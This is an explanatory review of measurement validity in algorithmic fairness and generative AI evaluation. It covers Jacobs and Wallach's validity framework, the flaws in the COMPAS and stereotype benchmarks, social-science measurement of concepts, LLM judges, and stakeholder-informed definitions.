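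A case from US healthcare illustrates several types of validity. Some hospitals and insurers use models to choose patients for programmes that offer extra help with complex illnesses. The patients with the greatest needs should benefit most, and many of the models use the cost of care as a stand-in for need. But cost also depends on access to care, which is a problem of content validity. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues studied one such model and found that only 18% of the patients it selected were Black. Given the poorer average health of Black Americans, one might expect the opposite pattern, so the measurements also failed on discriminant validity. They failed on predictive validity too, because Black and white patients with the same predicted costs were not equally healthy. As a result, the model made existing health disparities worse.

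Obermeyer's team could show this because it had separate data on patients' health. Such data is harder to get for crime. COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to score a defendant's risk of reoffending, counts a new arrest within two years as reoffending. Arrest records include false arrests and omit crimes that lead to no arrest. Comparing COMPAS with another tool would not help if that tool also relied on arrests, since the two could agree while sharing the same fault.

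An invented example shows how hard such a fault can be to see. Suppose groups A and B each have 1,000 people, and 200 people in each group commit an offence. Police arrest half of the offenders in group A, a quarter of those in group B, and nobody else. The records then show an arrest rate of 10% (100 people) in group A and 5% (50 people) in group B, although 20% of each group offended.

A tool that predicted every one of these arrests would look perfect on held-out data, with error rates of zero in both groups. Yet it would miss 100 of the 200 offenders in group A and 150 of the 200 in group B, and members of group A would look twice as risky as members of group B. In reality, nobody knows what share of offenders the police arrest in each group. The validity checks can show that arrests are a poor stand-in for offending, but not how large the error is without other data on offending.

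Jacobs and Wallach also used cases in which other people had already exposed the harms, and explained in hindsight how the checks could have found them. The cases make the method plausible, but they do not show how often a team using it in advance would catch a problem.

### Is fairness too contested to measure?

People have disagreed for millennia about what fairness means. Jacobs and Wallach accept that it is "essentially contested", which means that it has several context-dependent meanings that sometimes conflict. In some research traditions, scholars must agree on a single meaning before they measure anything. Jacobs and Wallach follow a more practical tradition, which only requires researchers to state the meaning they have chosen. Others can then judge the instrument against that meaning, or argue about the meaning itself.

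They apply this to a dispute over COMPAS. Journalists at ProPublica found that it wrongly rated Black defendants as high risk more often than white defendants, and wrongly rated white defendants as low risk more often than Black defendants. Its maker, Northpointe, replied that defendants with a high-risk score were equally likely to reoffend whether they were Black or white. If the groups have different rates of recorded reoffending, an imperfect tool cannot provide both the equal error rates ProPublica wanted and high-risk scores that imply the same chance of reoffending for each group, as Northpointe wanted.

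The two invented groups show why. Suppose a new tool flags 80% of the people whom police later arrest and 10% of everyone else, in both groups. In group A it flags 170 people, and police later arrest 80 of them, or 47%. In group B it flags 135, and police later arrest 40, or 30%. The error rates are equal, but a flagged person in group A is more likely to be arrested later than a flagged person in group B.

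Jacobs and Wallach conclude that the two sides disagreed about values, and that arguing in mathematical terms hid this from the people the tool affects. That is persuasive, but the invented groups suggest that measurement can also contribute to such a conflict. Both groups offend at the same rate, so if the tool had equal error rates for actual offending, flagged people in both groups would be equally likely to offend. The conflict in this example therefore comes entirely from using arrests to stand in for offending.

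Stating a definition of fairness also doesn't settle who gets to choose it. Jacobs and Wallach want debates about values to be open to the people affected, but they offer no procedure for when those people disagree. A company could openly pick a convenient definition and measure it well. Consequential validity helps somewhat, because it rules out uses that compromise "values that we wish to uphold", but someone still has to decide who "we" refers to.

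Race and gender are also contested. Jacobs and Wallach prefer people to report their own, and warn that inferring them from other data is likely to cause harm. The teams in Holstein and colleagues' study that had no such data therefore have no good way to calculate parity metrics for individuals.

### An audit of stereotype tests

A benchmark is a standard set of test items with a rule for scoring a system's answers. *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon* (Blodgett, Lopez and colleagues, including Wallach, 2021) examined four benchmarks for stereotypes in language systems, each of which uses pairs of contrasting sentences. In StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, a language model shows a bias if it assigns a higher probability to the stereotyped sentence in well over half of the pairs. WinoBias and Winogender test whether a system identifies the person "he" or "she" refers to more accurately when the pronoun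 matches the gender stereotype of that person's occupation.

The title comes from a StereoSet item about race that begins "I really like Norweigan salmon", misspelling included. The model must then choose between a sentence about an exchange student who stars in art shows and drama performances and one about an exchange student who stars on the football team. The item confuses nationality with race, describes a fish rather than people, and offers continuations unrelated to the first sentence. A CrowS-Pairs item compares a Scottish horse with an American one.

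Other faults are less obvious. One StereoSet pair contrasts a "caring" mother with a "mean" one. The harmful stereotype is that mothers are more caring than fathers, which the pair cannot detect because both versions are about a mother.

Four of the authors drew up a list of such faults and checked random samples of 100 items from each benchmark, or all 120 in the case of Winogender. The table gives their estimates:

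| Benchmark | Items with any fault | Items with more than basic wording or consistency errors |
|---|---|---|
| StereoSet, choosing a word | 94% | 90% |
| StereoSet, choosing the next sentence | 100% | 91% |
| CrowS-Pairs | 97% | 93% |
| WinoBias, items that grammar can settle | 62% | 52% |
| WinoBias, items that need world knowledge | 78% | 72% |
| Winogender | 42% | 41% |

Careful proofreading would therefore fix few items. The two benchmarks that did worst, StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, relied on crowdworkers to write sentences, while researchers wrote the items for the other two. Blodgett and colleagues looked for signs that the benchmarks' makers had a clear definition of stereotyping, whatever it was, and often found none.

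They also questioned the scoring of StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, which treat a 50% preference for stereotypes as ideal without a clear reason. A model could reach 50% by favouring a harmful stereotype in half of the pairs. The score also doesn't measure whether the model would ever produce either sentence in a pair.

The audit did not rescore any model after removing the faulty items, so it does not show how far published scores were off. But a better score is hard to interpret when it is unclear what most of the items measure.

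### Later use and criticism

Holstein came to work on the toolkit Fairlearn, whose user guide, *Fairness in Machine Learning*, now explains validity with examples from Jacobs and Wallach.

Other researchers have turned individual types of validity into tests. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) presents a test of whether an algorithm predicts the wrong quantity. An algorithm can do this and still satisfy a parity metric, as in the invented arrest example. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) adapts convergent and discriminant validity to examine 56 AI benchmarks.

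*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) also uses the framework's seven types to examine LLM judges, which are large language models that rate the output of other AI systems. Jacobs and Wallach left out agreement between raters, which they considered less relevant to quantitative methods, but it matters a great deal when several people or models score the same answer. In *Measurement Without Validity*, Caban (2026) looked at 55 papers on evaluating AI agents and found that 26 reported no measure of agreement that corrects for chance. Caban adds that agreement is not enough, because raters who all see the same distorted evidence can agree on a wrong score.

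Caban also says Jacobs and Wallach showed that fairness metrics "routinely" measure something other than their stated target. That overstates their evidence, since they argued from selected cases and did not survey metrics to see how common the problem is.

Direct criticism of *Measurement and Fairness* is hard to find, but some recent work disagrees about how to put validity into practice. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) rejects the traditional checklist of content, criterion and construct validity in favour of gathering evidence continuously within a single programme. Jacobs and Wallach would probably agree, since they call validity a matter of degree, but their table of seven types is easy to use as a checklist. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) argues that construct validity will improve benchmarks only if researchers apply formal measurement models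 to the results. This is a fair challenge to *Measurement and Fairness*, which reasons about other people's findings and fits no models of its own.

Many developers still don't say what they want to measure. According to *Toward Valid Measurement Of (Un)fairness For Generative AI* (2025), designers of unfairness measures have often concentrated on building the instrument and neglected to define fairness for the setting where it will be used. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) cites a review of 445 benchmarks for large language models, more than half of which had a contested definition of the concept they were meant to measure, or no definition. Under Jacobs and Wallach's standard, developers may use a contested definition if they state it openly, but they need some definition to check the benchmark against.

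## Evaluating generative AI: define the concept before building the test

Generative AI made undefined concepts a bigger problem for evaluators. Earlier evaluations in machine learning mostly measured how accurately a model predicted something. In a December 2025 Microsoft Research podcast, Wallach said that evaluators now want to measure diagnostic ability, memorization or harmful content. These are more like the concepts social scientists study, such as democracy and personality traits. Wallach drew on earlier work with social scientists to propose a similar approach for AI.

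Wallach had already written a long tutorial on computational social science, with slides and a full script, for the 2015 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). Wallach never put it online because it seemed to need more work. Wallach reread it in 2025 while working on a paper about evaluating generative AI and was stunned by how good it was. Because the tutorial is unpublished, outsiders cannot check how much of the later approach it contained.

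Wallach also runs the Sociotechnical Alignment Center, a small applied science team at Microsoft Research. The team was using large language models (LLMs) in its evaluations in 2022, well before LLM judges became common. Wallach worried that others would think badly of the team for this and shared little about it, but now regrets missing the chance to start an industry-wide discussion.

### From a concept to a number

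The 2025 paper is by twenty authors, including Abigail Jacobs. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that evaluating generative AI is "a social science measurement challenge". They adapt a framework that the political scientists Robert Adcock and David Collier published in 2001. According to *A Shared Standard for Valid Measurement of Generative AI Systems' Capabilities* (2024), Adcock and Collier had criticized their own field for paying too little attention to whether measurements reflect the concepts behind them. The adapted framework has four levels:

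1. The background concept includes all the meanings that people associate with a concept.
2. The systematized concept is an explicit definition, tied to things that people can observe.
3. The measurement instruments are the guidelines, classifiers and scoring rules that put the definition into practice.
4. The measurements are the results.

Suppose a team wants to measure how much a chatbot's outputs demean social groups. The background concept covers every social group and every idea of what "demeaning" means. The team might narrow the groups to women, people over 40 and people with disabilities. It could then use research in linguistics and social psychology to list patterns of text that demean these groups, such as comparing them to animals, objects or diseases. Each pattern becomes an indicator, a variable that counts how often the pattern occurs in an output. The definition must also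 include a rule for combining the indicators, which in this case is to add them up.

Next, the team chooses who will count. Sociolinguists are good at identifying such patterns, members of the groups may notice what others miss, and crowdworkers are cheaper but need more training. The team writes guidelines with examples and counterexamples, then runs pilot studies to find instructions that people interpret differently.

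Wallach and colleagues imagine a colleague noticing that the list of patterns leaves out slurs. Some invented counts for three outputs show how much that could matter:

| Output | Animals | Objects | Diseases | Slurs | Total without slurs | Total with slurs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| All three | 3 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 10 |

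Including slurs doubles the total, and output B goes from the least demeaning to the most. Leaving them out of the definition is a failure of content validity, because they are an important part of the concept. Checking the annotators' work would not reveal the omission, since they could follow the guidelines perfectly and still give output B a zero. Comparing their counts with those of a classifier trained to find the same three patterns would not help either, just as comparing two risk tools does not help if both rely on arrests.

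An instrument can also fail to match a good definition. If a software bug dropped the disease comparisons from the sum, the total with slurs would be 9 instead of 10. The team would have to fix the program, whereas the missing slurs require a change to the definition. To check discriminant validity, the team could compare its counts with a measure of hostile text. The two should overlap, though an output that only insults the user personally should count as hostile but add nothing to the team's total.

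How to interpret the total also depends on where the outputs come from. Ten demeaning phrases in three everyday conversations would be more alarming than ten in conversations where testers were trying to provoke abuse. Using the counts to block outputs raises a question of consequential validity, because a company that did so might also block advice for a disabled person who wants to write about facing such insults.

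### Benchmarks without a clear definition

Wallach and colleagues argue that machine learning researchers often go straight from the background concept to the instruments. StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, whose faulty items Blodgett and colleagues had catalogued, give only a general definition of a stereotype, so the crowdworkers had to decide for themselves whether, for example, a true generalization about a group can be a stereotype.

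Mathematical reasoning also has several competing definitions. The MATH benchmark refers to "problem-solving abilities", while FrontierMath, a set of hard problems run by the research organization Epoch AI, refers to "AI's potential contributions to mathematical research". Some benchmarks score only the final answer, and others also score the reasoning steps. Wallach and colleagues cite a 2022 finding that scores can correlate with how often particular numbers appear in a model's training data, even though that frequency should have nothing to do with reasoning.

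Models have since become far better at these tests. In *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026), QbitAI reported that Epoch AI had declared Tier 4 of FrontierMath saturated, meaning it no longer separates the best models. A high score shows that a model can solve the problems. But contributing to research also involves choosing which problems are worth solving, and a set of ready-made problems does not test that. New theorems are more direct evidence that a model can contribute to research.

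Sometimes the result depends on a single threshold. Suppose a model repeats 40 consecutive tokens (words or parts of words) from an article in its training data. It has regurgitated training data if the definition requires 30 tokens, but not if it requires 50. The definition also has to specify whether a translation counts. These choices affect disputes about privacy and copyright.

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), who are outside Wallach's group, reviewed 445 articles from leading machine learning and language processing conferences. This gives much broader evidence of the problem than the examples in *Position*, and *The Benchmark Trap* took its figure on contested and missing definitions from this review. Bean and colleagues warn that a benchmark can mislead researchers and policymakers when its tasks are weakly linked to what it is meant to measure. They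 also offer benchmark designers a checklist, but a survey of existing benchmarks cannot show that the checklist would produce better ones.

### Objections and a rival view

Wallach and colleagues also answer objections they had heard in conversation. One is that current evaluations are flawed but "kind of work". They reply that this is no longer enough now that people use generative AI so widely, and that a lack of standards makes it hard to compare systems' risks. Another objection is that people already check their instruments against labelled data. Wallach and colleagues reply that this tests only one narrow kind of validity. The invented counts illustrate their point, because labels based on the definition that leaves out slurs would confirm output B's count of zero.

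Another objection is that evaluating AI isn't social science. Wallach and colleagues reply that people use these systems for subjective, human tasks, so many of the concepts being evaluated are closely tied to society. Some evaluators also say they lack the time or money to consult social scientists. The researchers answer that a team can use the framework without them, but that outside advice is probably wise when the stakes are high.

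*Position* answers "Correct" to the complaint that adopting the framework will be a lot of work, but argues that any real improvement would be. It adds that computer science has benefited from similar separations before, as when IBM separated the logical structure of its System/360 computers from the physical hardware in the 1960s. These replies make a good case that vague definitions cause confusion. It is less clear whether the extra step is worth the effort, since *Position* reports no experiment that compares evaluations with and without it.

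A rival view is that benchmarks can be useful even if they measure a concept badly. The computer scientist Moritz Hardt defends them as a way to rank models. *Position* (2025), a separate paper that calls for tests designed specifically for AI, summarizes the evidence. When researchers rebuilt the test sets of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two collections of labelled images, the models' accuracy changed but their ranking did not. Later studies found stable rankings under many other changes to the data. Someone who only wants to know which of two methods is better may therefore not need a precise definition of "recognizing objects".

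This is a strong argument for using benchmarks to compare methods, but it has limits. The same summary notes that rankings are stable only when all the models are trained on the same data, and competing LLMs are not. The rebuilt tests also used new images for the same task, so they don't show what happens when the definition changes. If outputs A and B in the table came from two chatbots, A's chatbot would rank as more demeaning under a definition that excludes slurs, but B's would if the definition included them. A ranking also can't show whether even the best system is safe enough for a company to release.

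### Why practitioners reject published instruments

For *Understanding and Meeting Practitioner Needs When Measuring Representational Harms* (2025), Harvey, Sheng and colleagues, including Wallach, interviewed twelve people who evaluate real products about measuring representational harms. These harms occur when a system demeans a social group, portrays it unfavourably or fails to recognize that it exists. The interviewees, who spoke to the researchers in the summer of 2024, knew of many public datasets and tools, but no more than two of them had used any one instrument. Five had been unable to use any.

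Seven interviewees said that instruments did not define their concepts clearly or connect them to existing theory. One had examined a dataset that was supposed to measure gender bias in hate speech detectors, and found that many samples just contained gender-related words. Six distrusted public benchmarks because a model might have seen the test items in training. All twelve had rejected instruments that did not fit their own product closely enough. Scores were also hard to interpret. One interviewee said that after getting a number, you have to ask "when will this number become problematic?"

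Better definitions would not solve all of this. Some companies could not send customer data to outside tools or use datasets with unsuitable licences, and some employees had no time to look for existing instruments. One organization wanted a small set of test cases that must never fail, as in software engineering, rather than a large benchmark. Harvey and colleagues advise designers to publish their definitions with their instruments and to show what scores are typical on known data. They also want instruments to be adaptable, but acknowledge that an instrument closely fitted to one product is usually harder to adapt to another.

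Harvey and colleagues got only one interview from emailing 73 strangers. People who had struggled with public instruments may also have been more willing to talk. Like Holstein and colleagues' earlier interviews about fairness, the study is better at identifying obstacles than at showing how common they are.

### When raters can reasonably disagree

Many companies now use LLM judges in place of human raters. To check a judge, evaluators usually ask several people to rate each item, combine their ratings into one "gold label", and count how often the judge agrees with it. This assumes that each item has one correct rating. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025), which Wallach co-wrote, examines what happens when an item has more than one.

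Suppose 100 people rate whether a joke is toxic. Thirty think that only "yes" is reasonable, thirty think that only "no" is, and forty think that both are. If everyone has to choose one answer, and a fraction f of the undecided forty choose "yes", the share of "yes" answers is

0.3 + 0.4f

With f = 0.25 the share is 40%, so the gold label is "not toxic". With f = 0.75 the share is 60%, and the label becomes "toxic", even though nobody's view of the joke has changed. A judge can therefore look wrong just because it resolves close calls differently from people.

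Guerdan and colleagues propose asking raters to select every answer they find reasonable. In this example, 70% would include "yes" and 70% would include "no", so the ratings would show the ambiguity. The final version of *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* tested nine commercial LLMs on eleven rating tasks. In the worst case, the usual method picked a judge that performed 31% worse than the one picked by the new method, though the typical loss may be much smaller. A clearer definition would remove some of the ambiguity, for instance by stating whether a slur counts as toxic when members of the group it targets use it, but people may still have good reasons to disagree.

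### Having AI draft the definition

Writing a detailed definition takes so much work that evaluators often skip it. *AI-Assisted Systematization for Evaluating GenAI Systems* (Agarwal, Sheng and colleagues, including Wallach, 2026) tested whether AI could help. The researchers had OpenAI's o3 model define hate-based rhetoric and digital empathy, both with a single prompt and with several AI agents that reviewed the literature, simulated a discussion among experts, and then drafted and criticized a definition. For comparison, they put human-written definitions from earlier papers into the same format.

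One expert per concept spent about 15 hours scoring the definitions from 1 to 5, with 5 the best:

| Quality | Hate: agents | Hate: prompt | Hate: papers | Empathy: agents | Empathy: prompt | Empathy: papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Can guide measurement | 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Fine distinctions | 3 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Traceable sources and decisions | 3 | – | 4 | 2 | – | 5 |
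| Completeness | 4 | – | 4 | 4 | – | 4 |
| Relevance to stakeholders | 4 | – | 2 | 4 | – | 4 |

The single prompt left no record of how the model had reached its definition, so the experts could not score the last three qualities. All three definitions of hate-based rhetoric got the lowest possible score for clarity. One of the AI drafts defined race and ethnicity as "references to groups by race and ethnicity", which is circular. Another used phrases such as "here for you" as one way to identify emotional support. The older papers were not written for this format, so their low scores are not good evidence that AI writes better definitions than people.

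Agarwal and colleagues also measured how much the definitions overlap. They labelled the same texts under two definitions, then tested how well the labels from one predicted the labels from the other. For each label, the recoverability score is

R = 1 − CE / H

where H is the uncertainty about the label before the prediction and CE the uncertainty that remains after it. Zero means the first definition doesn't help at all, and 1 means it predicts the label perfectly. If a label applies to half of the texts, H is 1 bit, and a prediction that leaves 0.6 bits gives a score of 0.4.

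The lowest average score, 0.124, came from using the human-written definition of empathy to predict the labels from the single-prompt definition. The highest, 0.505, came from using the agents' definition of hate-based rhetoric to predict the labels from the single-prompt definition of that concept. Even then, about half of the uncertainty remained. Labelling errors could account for some of it, but the scores suggest that two serious attempts to define the same concept can lead to quite different measurements.

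Both experts were also co-authors and could often recognize which method had produced a definition. Each concept had only one expert, so it is unclear whether another would have given similar scores. Agarwal and colleagues also did not test whether the AI-written definitions improved the resulting measurements, or whether practitioners found the process easier. So far, the drafts look useful as a starting point for people to correct.

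### Asking the people affected

Simulated experts cannot represent the people a system affects. Wallach and colleagues argue in *Position* that a separate written definition lets these people take part, because they can dispute what it includes without understanding the software. Nguyen, Garcia-Gathright and colleagues, including Wallach, tried this in six workshops with 23 people in New York (*Validating and Refining Measurements for Generative AI Evaluation Via Stakeholder Engagement*, 2026).

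The workshops tested an existing definition of erasure, roughly speech that disempowers social groups by treating people or their circumstances as more alike than they are. The definition lists twelve patterns, such as denying a group's suffering or treating two groups as the same. Participants gave their own examples before they saw the list, and many matched it. They gave no examples of six of the patterns but agreed that these were erasure once they saw them. That agreement is weaker support because the researchers had suggested the answer.

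They also thought most of the definition's exclusion patterns were too broad, because not every exclusion is erasure. They did not consider "This event is limited to women only" to be erasure, but changed their minds when a similar statement told trans women to make their own spaces. They described erasure as building up when institutions and media repeatedly leave information out. An instrument that scores one output at a time could miss this. For example, a hundred AI-written biographies of scientists might each be accurate even though none is about a woman.

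The researchers did not give participants the final say over the definition, so the workshops leave open who should decide when people disagree. The group was also small, and 17 of the 23 participants were between 25 and 34. In *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics*, Johnson, Sudharsan and colleagues (2026) worked with three communities on rules for scoring images. They faced a conflict between close participation, which takes time, and companies' desire for evaluations they can automate and run on a large scale. Nguyen and colleagues address this conflict by concentrating participation on the definition and automating the measurements that follow.

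Some faults in a definition will appear only after people start using the system. *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025), which Wallach co-wrote, compares this with the history of the thermometer. Better instruments changed scientists' understanding of temperature, which led to better instruments. Evaluators of AI should likewise expect to revise their definitions. For example, a company might discover that users often misunderstand its model's code, even though the code runs correctly. It could then add readability to its definition of good code and test for it before the next release.
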